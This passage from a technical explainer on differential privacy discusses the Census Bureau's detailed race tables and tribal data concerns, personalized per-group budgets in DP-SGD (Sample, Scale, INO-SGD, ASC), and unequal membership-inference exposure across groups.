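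The amount of detail published for a group depends on its count. The algorithm uses a tenth of each group's budget to produce a noisy total, which it compares with public thresholds. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Data Available for 2020 Census Detailed Race, Ethnicity, and American Indian* (2023), a detailed group with a noisy total below 500 in a state or the nation gets only a total. At 500 or more it gets counts by sex in 4 age bands, at 1,000 or more in 9 bands, and at 7,000 or more in 23 bands. For counties and smaller areas, the thresholds are 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000. The algorithm uses the remaining nine-tenths of the group's budget to produce the noisy counts in whichever table the group gets.

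The algorithm must use the noisy total. If it used the true total, someone who knew that a group had either 499 or 500 members could tell which from seeing 4 age bands in its table.

### What one person loses

People in the tables of a level with a budget of 0.008 can lose more than 0.008, because they also appear in the tables of other levels and often in several tables of the same level. Somebody in Schuyler County, New York, who reports only Dutch ancestry belongs to both "Dutch alone" and "Dutch alone or in any combination", in the county and in the state. A person can report up to eight races and one ethnicity, so they can belong to up to nine groups at each level.

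The algorithm sets its noise for that extreme case. If a level has budget ρ_i, each group in it gets ρ_i/9. A person who belongs to m groups at that level therefore loses m · ρ_i/9. The eleven budgets add up to 4.944, so somebody who belongs to m groups at every level loses m · 4.944/9 in total:

| Groups at each level | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Attacker's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 7.7 | 70% |
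| 2 | 1.10 | 11.2 | 77% |
| 9 | 4.94 | 26.3 | 94% |

The last column is again for an attacker who knows every other record and starts out 50% sure. People who live outside tribal areas lose slightly less privacy because they belong to no group at that level.

Two people in the same table can have very different protection, because each person's privacy loss depends on how many other tables include them. Suppose two people are in the table for the Navajo Nation alone or in combination with other groups. One reports only Navajo and has a privacy loss of two-ninths of the level's budget. The other reports Navajo and seven more groups and has a loss of at least eight-ninths. The table still has a single budget, which determines its accuracy. The Bureau promises everybody the same 4.944, but people who report a single race have a stronger, unadvertised guarantee. The Bureau can't tell outsiders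 who has it, because that would reveal how many races those people reported.

Limiting people to three races would have cut the maximum number of groups per person from nine to four and reduced the margins of error by a third at the same privacy loss. It would also have dropped some people from groups they belong to, and the Bureau's policy committee kept the limit at eight races. Other census tables add to the total privacy loss. *SafeTab-H* (Sexton, Berghel and colleagues, 2024) describes the companion household tables, which use the same kinds of level and the same maximum of nine groups.

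### The revised guarantee

The figure of 4.944 assumes add/remove neighbours. The Bureau publishes the exact total population of the United States, so it also states its guarantees for replacement neighbours, which have the same total. When the tables came out in September 2023, the stated ρ for replacement neighbours was 19.776. In October 2024, the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024) halved it to 9.888, using a new proof for the same published data.

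The old figure is four times 4.944, which is what group privacy gives for two people. That rule allows for the worst case, in which both people shift the same count in the same direction. In a replacement, one person leaves and another arrives. If both belong to the same group, that group's count does not change. The largest loss occurs when they have no groups in common, and up to 18 different counts at a level each change by 1. Each count has its own noise, so the losses add, and the total is twice 4.944. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε falls from about 62 to about 40. Both values are large. A stated budget is an upper bound, so a better proof can lower it without changing anyone's actual exposure.

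### The dispute over tribal data

Tribal organisations objected to the Bureau's new methods before any of these tables appeared. In a 2021 letter, the National Congress of American Indians warned the Bureau of the "unacceptable impact" that inaccurate data could have on Tribal Nations. Tribal governments use census figures to plan things like shops and childcare, and many of the groups are small.

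Gregg, Trostle and Liebler (2023), in *New 2020 Census Rules Make It Harder to Navigate Native American Data*, examined the thresholds while they were still provisional. They found that about 80% of the tribal groups that previously had full tables for people living in tribal areas would no longer get ages by sex. In 2010, the Bureau published a count of 394 people for the Prairie Island Indian Community, with 104 age categories for each sex. Under the new thresholds, it would publish only the total. But groups with fewer than 100 members, for which the Bureau published nothing in 2010, would get a total for the first time.

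The Bureau told the Associated Press (2023) that it had reduced the number of tables for tribes because of privacy concerns. The proof for SafeTab-P suggests a narrower reason. Each person falls into exactly one combination of sex and age band, so a table with 23 bands uses no more of the privacy budget than one with 4, or than a single total. For a given budget, the thresholds keep unreliable figures from users but don't add privacy for the people in the tables. Haney and colleagues say that comparisons of relative error were instrumental in setting the thresholds. At the same ρ, the Bureau could have published a national table of the Prairie Island community by sex and 4 age bands, with about 50 people in each cell and a margin of error of 3.

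The lowest thresholds tend to make small published counts too high. In a county, the Bureau leaves out any detailed group whose noisy total is below 22, so that the tables rarely list groups with no members there. A tribe with 15 members in a county passes this test only about one time in eight, and when it does, its published count is at least 22.

Gregg and colleagues also report large errors for individual tribal areas, including counts of American Indian and Alaska Native residents that fell by as much as 38%. Those figures come from tests of a different census product on 2010 data, not from SafeTab-P. The Bureau has published the settings and the code for these tables, so the error from the noise can be calculated, although a critic quoted by the Associated Press said that nobody knows how inaccurate the tribal data are. For a tribe with 4,000 people in its area, the noise gives a margin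 of error of 11 people. Errors in the census itself can be larger. Gregg and colleagues cite an error rate of 5.6% for American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations, which would be 224 people in that tribe. For a tribe with 40 people in its area, the same margin of 11 is more than a quarter of the count.

The Census Bureau's National Advisory Committee (2021) cited the federal government's trust responsibility towards Tribal Nations in asking that no tribal area with at least one resident have a published count of zero. Under zCDP, the Bureau could only guarantee this by never publishing a zero for an empty area either. If empty areas sometimes showed zero and areas with one resident never did, a zero would prove that nobody lived there, and the divergence between the two cases would be infinite.

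## Training a model with a different budget for each group

For a single average, separate budgets were little better for the hospital than leaving out its strictest patients. Training a model uses the records thousands of times, and every use adds to the privacy loss, so noise is a bigger obstacle and larger budgets for some patients could help more. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues introduced two versions of DP-SGD that give each group its own budget. Sample varies how often a group's records enter the batches, and Scale varies how far a record can move the model each time it is used.

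### Sample and Scale

Both methods use the way DP-SGD's settings determine the budget. With a sampling rate q, a noise multiplier σ and T steps, the Rényi divergence at order α is at most about

T · 2q²α/σ².

The formula holds only for some settings, and in practice a privacy accountant calculates the loss more precisely. But the formula shows that the budget depends mainly on the ratio q/σ. Either doubling the sampling rate q or halving the noise multiplier σ approximately quadruples the divergence, which roughly doubles ε.

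Suppose 34% of the hospital's patients have a budget of 1, 43% have 2 and 23% have 3, the same shares as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The hospital plans to use a sampling rate of 1% and a clip norm of 1. As an illustration, suppose that if every patient had the same budget, these settings would require a noise multiplier of 3 for a budget of 1, 1.5 for a budget of 2, and 1 for a budget of 3.

Sample uses the same noise and clip norm for everyone and finds a sampling rate for each group. The program starts with a noise multiplier of 3, which allows sampling rates of 1% for the strict group, 2% for the middle group and 3% for the lenient group. The average rate would then be 1.89%, and a batch would have 189 records instead of 100. The program lowers the noise slightly, which forces all three rates down, and repeats this until the average rate is 1%. It ends with a noise multiplier of 1.59 and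 rates of 0.53%, 1.06% and 1.59%.

The hospital could instead keep the higher rates and train with larger batches, or train for more steps. Boenisch and colleagues chose to lower the noise because either alternative would require retuning the other settings whenever patients changed their budgets.

Scale keeps the sampling rate at 1% for everyone. Ideally it would add less noise to the lenient patients' gradients, but DP-SGD adds noise only once per batch, to the sum of all the gradients. Scale therefore changes the caps. A group's effective noise multiplier is the standard deviation of the shared noise divided by that group's clip norm, so a group with a higher clip norm has less noise relative to its cap. If σ_p is the multiplier that group p needs and s_p is its share of the records, the program sets the shared multiplier to

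σ_shared = 1/(Σ s_p/σ_p)

and, starting from an ordinary clip norm of c, gives each group the clip norm

c_p = c · σ_shared/σ_p.

For the hospital, the sum is 0.34/3 + 0.43/1.5 + 0.23/1 = 0.63, so the shared multiplier is 1.59 instead of 3. This multiplier keeps the average clip norm at 1.

| Group | Share of patients | Budget | Noise multiplier needed | Clip norm | Share of the largest possible pull |
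|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34% | 1 | 3 | 0.53 | 18.0% |
| Middle | 43% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 45.5% |
| Lenient | 23% | 3 | 1 | 1.59 | 36.5% |

The last column compares how far each group could move the model if all its gradients reached their caps. The strict group could move it least, although it is much larger than the lenient group. Sample also gives the strict group the least influence, because only about 18 of the 100 records in a typical batch come from strict patients.

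A patient with a strict budget has as much influence relative to the noise as before, because her cap is 0.53 and the noise is 1.59, the same ratio as 1 to 3. The model learns more from the other two groups, so her influence falls only relative to theirs.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the three groups needed noise multipliers of 3.29, 1.87 and 1.40. Sample cut the shared multiplier to 1.97 and used rates of 1.2%, 2.2% and 3.1% in place of 2%. Scale's formula gives a shared multiplier of 2.01. (Boenisch and colleagues print 2.24, but that does not fit the clip norms they report.)

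Boenisch and colleagues also considered simpler designs. If each batch came from a single group, the program could add a different amount of noise for each group. But a batch of 100 would then contain 2.9% of the 3,400 strict patients instead of 1% of all 10,000, and much of the protection from sampling would be lost. Another design puts several copies of each lenient record into the data. If n copies landed in the same batch, one patient could shift the sum by n clip norms, and the Rényi divergence would grow with n².

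A third design treats all records alike at each step and removes each one when its budget runs out. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy*, warn that the model may forget what it learned from records removed early. With Sample and Scale, all groups use up their budgets at the last step.

### Why each group gets its own guarantee

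If the hospital trains with Scale, the accountant compares two versions of its data, one of which has an extra strict patient. It compares them one step at a time, starting each step from the same model, so the other patients' gradients are the same in both. The extra patient has a 1% chance of entering the batch and can then shift the gradient sum by at most 0.53. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.59, three times that maximum shift.

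For her, this is a step of ordinary DP-SGD with a sampling rate of 1% and a noise multiplier of 3, the settings the hospital would use if everyone had a budget of 1. Adding up the steps gives her ε = 1, whatever the other patients' caps are. A lenient patient can shift the sum by up to 1.59, so his noise multiplier is 1 and his budget is 3. The same argument works for Sample, using each group's own sampling rate. The argument holds only if each record enters each batch independently and the settings do not change when one patient joins or leaves, so the hospital has to treat the group sizes as public.

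Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, found that under Sample a patient's protection still depends on other people's budgets in a way that ε does not show. A pair such as ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻¹² is one point on a curve, because the same training run has a different ε at each δ. If more of the hospital's patients had strict budgets, Sample would use more noise and raise each patient's sampling rate to compensate. Each patient's ε at the chosen δ would stay the same, but the rest of the curve would change.

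Kaiser and colleagues calculated how much this matters for a record with ε = 8 in a dataset of 50,000. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the share of training records an attack correctly flags minus the share of other records it wrongly flags. Its theoretical maximum ranged from 0.15 to 0.4 and was higher when the other records had small budgets. Attacks on trained models showed the same trend. Kaiser and colleagues used a very small δ to bring out the effect, so it may be weaker with ordinary settings. Scale avoids the problem because a patient's sampling rate and noise multiplier depend only on her own budget.

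### How much accuracy the methods gain

Boenisch and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with ordinary DP-SGD on other tasks, again assigning the budgets at random in the same proportions. The table shows the percentage of test examples each model classified correctly, averaged over nine or ten runs.

| Task | Budgets | Smallest budget for all | Sample | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1, 2, 3 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
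| House numbers (SVHN) | 1, 2, 3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1, 2, 3 | 52.8 | 57.9 | 58.0 |
| Photographs, larger network | 5, 7.5, 10 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 5, 7.5, 10 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 76.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 5, 7.5, 10 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Language of a surname | 1, 2, 3 | 60.9 | 65.6 | 66.0 |

The gains range from 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points, and neither method is clearly better than the other. The gain was smallest on SNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and Sample's gain there was smaller than the typical variation between runs. The model for that task was BERT, which had already learned a lot from public text, and the smallest budget was 5, so noise was less of a problem.

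The gain also shrinks as more people choose the strict budget. With 54% of the CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 1, 37% at 2 and 9% at 3, accuracy was 56.8% with Sample and 56.7% with Scale.

The methods can handle many groups. In one MNIST experiment, Boenisch and colleagues used 100 groups with random budgets between 1 and 6, and both methods reached 98.2% accuracy. Training takes only slightly longer than with ordinary DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, it took 406 seconds with Sample and 414 with Scale, compared with 404 for DP-SGD.

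### Whether the baseline is fair

Part of the five-point gain on CIFAR-10 comes from retuning. For the main comparison, Boenisch and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each method. Ordinary DP-SGD went through the data about 30 times, Sample 60 times and Scale 70 times, with different clip norms and learning rates. When Sample and Scale used the settings tuned for ordinary DP-SGD, both reached 54.9%, so the separate budgets alone gained about two points and retuning added another three.

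Tuning each method separately is reasonable, since less noise can make longer training worthwhile. But a hospital would have to tune on its own patients' data, and each trial run reveals something about them. *INO-SGD* says that it leaves out this privacy loss, as other papers that propose such algorithms do. A method that has to be retuned for every new mix of budgets could have a larger uncounted privacy loss than one that does not.

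A stronger baseline is to drop the strict records and train on the rest with one larger budget. On MNIST, this means dropping the records with a budget of 1 and using a budget of 2 for the others. With 34% of records strict, this baseline reached 97.6% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for a budget of 1 for everyone and 97.8% for Sample, so it achieved about four-fifths of Sample's gain. With 54% strict, it reached 97.1% against 97.6% for Sample, or about two-fifths of the gain.

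Boenisch and colleagues also trained on one group at a time with ordinary DP-SGD, starting with the strictest group and moving to the next when a group's budget ran out. Accuracy was 97.4% when the strictest group held 34% of the data and 97.3% when it held 54%. All these figures are close to the limit for MNIST, where even training with a budget of 3 for everyone gives only about 98.2%.

These results partly support Cyffers and Ziani's conjecture that separate budgets add little once the strictest people are left out. The experiments used only MNIST, an easy dataset on which losing a third of the images does little harm. Boenisch and colleagues do not report the same comparison for CIFAR-10, where data are scarcer relative to the difficulty of the task, so we can't tell from their paper how many of the five points would remain. Assigning budgets at random also favours dropping, because no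 digit loses more than its share of images, whereas a stigmatised disease might at the hospital.

### Teacher ensembles and federated learning

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) is an alternative to DP-SGD for training a private model. The hospital would split its records among many separate models, called teachers. The teachers vote on the labels of a public dataset, the program adds noise to the votes, and a student model learns from the labelled public data. To give groups different budgets, the program can either copy lenient records to several teachers, or train each teacher on records that share a budget and give more weight to the votes of teachers trained on lenient records.

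With the same mix of budgets, the weighted version reached 95.3% on MNIST and 33.2% on CIFAR-10. Sample reached 97.8% and 54.9%, using settings tuned for ordinary DP-SGD. Boenisch and colleagues left out some training techniques that could have improved the student, so the true gap may be smaller.

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together without pooling their records. Each hospital calculates updates from its own data, and a server combines them. Liu and colleagues let every patient have a separate budget. In each round, the server picks hospitals at random with equal probability, and each chosen hospital samples its records at rates that depend on the patients' budgets. An attacker does not know which hospitals took part, which adds to the protection from sampling the records.

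Liu and colleagues also replaced Boenisch and colleagues' search for the sampling rates, which takes about a second per group. That is fast enough for three groups but too slow if thousands of patients each have a different budget. Liu and colleagues instead simulate the total privacy loss for a range of sampling rates, fit an exponential curve to the results, and read the rate for any budget off the curve. *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending* (2025) describes a method that gives each participant its own budget and varies the clip norms and sampling rates from round to round.

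### Accuracy for each group

Average test accuracy can hide large differences between groups, even when all groups share a single budget. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained models on MNIST after removing all but 500 of the 5,851 images of the digit 8. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of the 8s in the test set and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

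A batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, so the model needed their gradients. Early in training, those gradients were several times as long as the others, so clipping shrank them the most. With clipping but no noise, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so most of the loss appeared only when clipping and noise were combined. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps in other tasks. In a model that classified faces by gender, accuracy fell more for darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of the 30,000 training images, than for lighter-skinned ones.

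Separate budgets can make a group lose accuracy even if it is as large as the others, depending on how the budgets relate to the data. In a test on MNIST, Boenisch and colleagues randomly assigned a budget of 1 to 54% of the training images. The table shows accuracy on these images after 80 passes through the data.

| Training method | Accuracy on the strict images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DP-SGD on the strict images alone | 95.4% |
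| Ordinary DP-SGD on all images, budget 1 for everyone | 96.6% |
| Scale | 97.3% |
| Sample | 97.4% |

When some images of a 7 have a strict privacy budget and others a lenient one, the model learns the same shape from both. The lenient images therefore give the strict group a better model without any loss of privacy.

The results are very different when a whole class has a strict budget. In another experiment, Boenisch and colleagues gave one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a budget of 1, 2 or 3 and left the other nine at 2. They repeated this for every class, and the table shows the averages.

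| Budget of the chosen class | Accuracy on that class | Accuracy on the other nine | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.6% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 26.4% | 56.8% | 53.8% |

Lowering one class's budget from 2 to 1 halved the accuracy on that class. Cats did worst, falling from 32.6% to 6.7%. Accuracy on aeroplanes fell from 55.2% to 25.8%, but rose to 67.8% when they had the larger budget instead. Overall accuracy changed by only about one percentage point in either direction, so a hospital that checked only this figure would not notice the problem. Raising a class's budget did not improve overall accuracy, because the other nine classes lost slightly more in total than the chosen class gained.

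The model is also much less accurate on the strict class than it would be if every class were strict. When all images had a budget of 1, accuracy averaged 52.8% over the ten classes. When only one class had a budget of 1 and the others had a budget of 2, accuracy on the strict class averaged 26.4%, even though its guarantee was the same. The two figures come from separate experiments, but differences in settings are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Each image of the strict class has about half as much influence on the model as an image of any other class. This has roughly the same effect as making the class half as common in the training data, so the model tends to choose another class when the prediction is uncertain.

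The same effect can reduce differences between classes. With a budget of 3 for everyone, an MNIST model recognised 99.1% of the 1s but only 97.0% of the 9s. Boenisch and colleagues tuned ten budgets by hand until the accuracies were nearly equal, with a final budget of 0.5 for the digit 1 and 6.1 for the digit 9. The accuracy gap between the best and worst digits fell from 2.03 points to 0.39 with Sample and 0.88 with Scale. (They write that this experiment used CIFAR-10, but the caption and the accuracies show that it was MNIST.) The 9s get a weaker privacy guarantee in exchange, with a budget more than twelve times that of the 1s, and whether that is fair is a question of policy.

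### Why strict groups lose accuracy

*INO-SGD* gives a mathematical explanation for the loss. At each step, the model moves in a direction set by the sum of all the groups' clipped gradients. Suppose there is one strict group S and one lenient group L, and write θ for the angle between their summed gradients. If all the gradients reach their caps, a group's pull is proportional to its sampling rate q, its number of records n and its clip norm c. A small step lowers the loss of both groups if

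1 + cos θ · (q_L · n_L · c_L)/(q_S · n_S · c_S)

is large enough. The exact threshold is a positive number that depends on the problem, and if the expression is below zero, the strict group's loss may rise.

With equal group sizes, sampling rates and clip norms, the fraction is 1, so the expression is never negative and is zero only if the two gradients point in opposite directions. With Scale's clip norms of 1.59 and 0.53, the fraction is 3, and the expression is negative when the angle between the gradients exceeds about 109 degrees. Large angles are likely early in training, when learning to recognise one class often conflicts with learning another.

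Without privacy, this setback is usually temporary. The lenient group's gradients shrink as the model learns that group's data, and the strict group then has more influence. But private training has a limited number of steps, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments in *INO-SGD*, the budgets ran out before the strict groups had recovered.

Simple remedies break the guarantee, have little effect or reduce accuracy. Sampling strict records more often, or raising their clip norm, would exceed their budgets. Multiplying the error on strict records by a constant has little effect, because clipping shortens the larger gradients again. Leaving out some of the lenient records satisfies every budget but wastes the larger ones and reduces accuracy. In a test with ten classes of fish and vehicles, where the fish had a budget of 1 and the vehicles 5, ordinary Sample classified 46.4% of the images correctly. Dropping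 a tenth of the lenient data reduced this to 43.9%, and dropping half reduced it to 40.7%.

Keeping only the records with the largest errors would focus training on what the model still has to learn, but it can exceed a strict patient's privacy budget. Suppose a batch has 16 records and the program discards the 8 with the smallest errors. A strict patient with a clip norm of 0.53 then joins, and her error is among the smallest. The program discards her record and keeps a lenient record, with a clip norm of 1.59, that it would otherwise have discarded. Her arrival can therefore change the sum by 1.59, three times what her budget allows.

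### How INO-SGD corrects the imbalance

The algorithm in *INO-SGD* gives records with small errors less weight but avoids this sudden switch. It sorts the batch from largest to smallest error and lays the records end to end along a line, where each record takes up a length equal to its clip norm. The weight is 1 along the line until a tail of fixed length at the end, where it falls gradually to 0. The algorithm multiplies each clipped gradient by the average weight over its record's stretch of the line.

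For example, suppose a batch has ten records with a clip norm of 1, and the weight falls evenly over a tail of length 4. The last four records then have weights of 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. A strict patient with a clip norm of 0.5 joins. Her error is the smallest, so her record takes the last 0.5 of the line. Its weight is 0.0625, so it can add at most about 0.03 to the sum. The other records move 0.5 further from the end, which raises the weights of those four by 0.094, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125. Together, these changes can shift the sum by at most 0.5, which is her clip norm. The same limit applies wherever her record falls in the order.

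INO-SGD therefore has the same privacy guarantee as Sample or Scale with the same settings. Sorting uses no extra privacy budget, because the errors come from the current model, which the earlier steps already protect. It also takes almost no extra time.

In the experiments, each class or group of classes had its own budget. For the strictest groups, INO-SGD was about 10 percentage points more accurate than Sample or Scale. Overall accuracy rose from 46.4% to 48.7% on the fish and vehicles, and from 63.4% to 66.7% on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 6 to 15. Some lenient groups lost a moderate amount of accuracy. The paper also tested INO-SGD on two medical datasets in which the likely positive cases had the smaller budgets. In the chest X-ray dataset, patients with pneumonia had a budget of 0.5 and healthy people had 5. The strict groups gained accuracy there too.

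The method helps strict groups only to the extent that the model does badly on their records, and its weights also help lenient patients whose cases are difficult. A version that put the strict records first and sorted by error only within each group did worse. On CIFAR-10 with ten budgets, the most lenient class was always in the tail, and the model never recognised more than 0.2% of that class's images.

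### Different settings with the same budget

Other methods also vary clip norms or sampling rates by group but give everyone the same budget. They are meant to correct the imbalance that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found, where small or difficult groups do worse under ordinary DP-SGD. An early example, DPSGD-F from *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), adjusts each group's clip norm during training.

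The most recent method, ASC, comes from *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) and aims to make the worst-served group's accuracy as high as possible. From time to time, the program measures each group's error, adds noise to it, and uses the result to set that group's share of each batch. A group with high error gets a larger share. Its records then enter batches more often, which would normally raise their privacy loss, so the program lowers the group's clip norm until every group has the same privacy loss per step.

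Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and a batch has 100 records. A batch contains one of these patients on average with ordinary sampling. If ASC gives the group ten places in each batch, the group's sampling rate rises from 1% to 10%, and its clip norm should be about a tenth as large according to the formula for Rényi divergence. Scale would instead give the group a higher clip norm at the same sampling rate, which would increase its budget.

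In very long training runs, raising a group's sampling rate hardly changes its largest possible influence on the model, because the clip norm falls as the rate rises. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues note that this limits how much any method of this kind can help a very small group, though their experiments did not reach that limit. The table shows accuracy on the worst-served group with ε = 1 for everyone.

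| Method | MNIST with few 8s | Photographs of celebrities | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DP-SGD | 20.4% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| DPSGD-F | 5.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Heavier weights for groups with large errors | 62.8% | 28.3% | 44.9% |
| ASC | 75.2% | 64.4% | 46.3% |

The groups in the second column combine gender with hair color (blond or other), and those in the third combine age with whether an account was fraudulent. Average accuracy over the groups also rose with ASC, from 84.8% to 86.3% on MNIST and from 67.8% to 75.9% on the photographs. DPSGD-F did poorly partly because the budget was small, since it did much better at values of ε above 1.

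Cairney-Leeming and colleagues set δ to one divided by twice the number of records, which is much larger than usually recommended. For the hospital's 10,000 patients, δ would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the 10⁻⁶ that Steinke suggests. A smaller δ would require more noise, which would probably lower these accuracies.

Their guarantee also compares only datasets that differ by replacing one record with another from the same group, so it does not hide which group a patient belongs to, even though every group has the same budget.

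## How exposed each group is in practice

A privacy budget limits how well any attack can do against a group's records. Attacks on real models usually fall far short of that limit, by an amount that differs between groups. A hospital that gives one group a budget of 1 and another a budget of 3 therefore knows the limit for each group, but it can only learn how exposed the groups are in practice by attacking models it has trained in the same way.

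### What a budget allows an attacker

Suppose somebody uses membership inference on the hospital's model to guess who was a patient. The attack flags some share of the real patients (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags some share of other people (the false positive rate). If S in the definition of differential privacy is the set of outputs that make the attacker flag a given person, the inequality becomes

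true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

The same inequality, applied to the outputs that don't make the attacker flag the person, gives a second limit, which takes over when budgets are large:

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − false positive rate − δ).

The table shows the ceilings for δ = 0. The advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate at the attacker's best setting.

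| Budget (ε) | Patients flagged at most, with 1% false positives | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.99 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 |

At budgets of about 5 or more, the ceiling rules out very little. At ε = 8, it constrains only an attacker who wrongly flags fewer than about one person in 3,000.

A mechanism often allows an attacker much less advantage than its ε suggests. For the hospital's total with two caps, ε alone would permit an advantage of 0.55 against group A and 0.85 against group B, but the noise limits these to 0.10 and 0.20. Attacks on trained models give only a lower bound on exposure, since an attack may fail because it was weak.

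### One budget, unequal exposure

Groups with the same budget can differ in how exposed they are. In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) define a group's vulnerability as the attacker's advantage on that group's records. They prove that, for the best possible attacker who knows the group, this advantage equals the total variation distance between the distributions of what the attacker observes for members (records used in training) and for non-members. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If 30% of a group's members have an error below some value and only 20% of comparable non-members do, this attacker's advantage is at least 0.10.

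A model can have the same average error on members and non-members and still expose a group, because the errors may be spread differently for the two. The usual check for overfitting, which compares averages, would miss this.

Kulynych and colleagues used artificial data to test how group size affects exposure. One group always had 2,500 training records, and the other had between 100 and 2,500. They trained 200 models for each combination, all with almost perfect test accuracy. The smaller the second group, the more exposed it was compared with the first. With neural networks, a small gap remained even when the groups were equally large, perhaps because the second group's data were harder to learn. With logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, the gap was no longer statistically significant once the second group had 500 records.

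More recent work on real data shows the same pattern. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), minority groups leaked more than others on every dataset. Some methods for making a model fairer reduced a group's risk, while others redistributed risk unevenly. Attacks that infer a sensitive attribute, such as a diagnosis, also work better on some groups. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) describes an attack that may do poorly over a whole dataset but very well on a few vulnerable groups. An attacker can look for those groups and target them, so a low average success rate is weak evidence that the hospital's smallest groups are safe.

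Differential privacy limits differences in vulnerability between groups because it limits how vulnerable each group can be. With ε = 1 for everybody, an attacker's advantage against any group lies between 0 and 0.46, so it can differ by at most 0.46 between groups. According to Kulynych and colleagues, fairness constraints protect more narrowly. If a model's outputs are similarly distributed for two groups, attackers who use only the outputs do about equally well on both, but an attacker who uses the model's errors may not.

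The vulnerability of small groups is also hard to measure. Kulynych and colleagues ran several attacks against a model that ignored its training data, so every group's true vulnerability was zero. One common method picks, for each group, the error threshold that best separates members from non-members. It gave a vulnerability of about 4% for a group of 50 records, because in a small group some threshold will separate the two sets by chance. A hospital that used this method on patients with a rare disease would find a vulnerability even if none existed.

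### Privacy loss record by record

An accountant for ordinary DP-SGD computes each record's privacy loss as though its gradient reached the clip norm at every step. Many gradients are much shorter. If the clip norm is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the noise is sixteen times as large as the contribution of a patient whose gradient has length 0.25. By the approximate formula for Rényi divergence, her privacy loss at that step is about a sixteenth of what the accountant computes.

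Yu, Kamath and colleagues calculated this smaller loss for each training example in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022). Their program measures the length of every example's gradient a few times per pass through the data, adds up the divergence for those lengths, and converts the total to an individual ε. The estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with exact values.

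On CIFAR-10, with a stated ε of 7.8, the ε for individual images ranged from 1.0 to 7.8. The median was 6.7, and about 35% of the images reached the stated ε. On the easier MNIST digits, with a stated ε of 2.4, the median was 0.43 and only about 3% of the images reached the stated ε.

The model did worst on the examples that lost the most privacy. The correlation between an example's ε and the logarithm of its final error was above 0.9 on every dataset. Among the CIFAR-10 classes, cats had the lowest accuracy, and their average ε of 7.3 was 44% higher than that of cars, which had the highest accuracy. In a model that classified faces by gender, faces labelled Asian had the lowest accuracy, and their average ε was 35% higher than that of faces labelled Indian, which had the highest accuracy. Group size can't fully explain these differences, since the Indian group was the second smallest of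 the four.

Examples with long gradients, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov linked to lower accuracy under clipping, therefore also use up more of the privacy budget. Yu and colleagues point out that giving these examples more weight, the usual remedy for lower accuracy, would widen the gap in privacy.

The clip norm affects the measured gap between groups. In a smaller CIFAR-10 network, lowering the clip norm from 1.5 to 0.5 times the typical initial gradient length raised the average ε from 4.8 to 7.4 for cats and from 4.2 to 5.5 for ships. With a very low clip norm, nearly 70% of the images used the whole budget.

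An individual ε is only an upper bound on privacy loss, so Yu and colleagues checked it with a simple attack, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. Against the private models, the attack did little better than chance for every group. Against models trained without privacy, it was right for 79.7% of cats and 61.4% of ships, the classes with the highest and lowest average ε in private training. Groups with a higher average ε therefore seem easier to attack, although the private models were too well protected for this attack to show the difference.

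The same accounting could also work when budgets differ by group. With Scale, the hospital's strict patients had a clip norm of 0.53 and the lenient ones 1.59. A lenient patient whose gradient norms never exceed 0.53 loses no more privacy than a strict patient whose gradients always reach that limit. A lenient group of routine cases and a strict group of unusual ones could therefore end up with similar privacy losses despite their different budgets.

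The hospital can't promise these lower figures in advance, because they depend on the course of the training run. It also shouldn't publish them as they are, because they depend on private data. Yu and colleagues show that each person can be told their own value without weakening anyone else's protection. The hospital can also publish the average over a dataset if it adds noise. When Yu and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 for this on CIFAR-10, the noisy averages were within about 1% of the true ones.

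### Auditing each group

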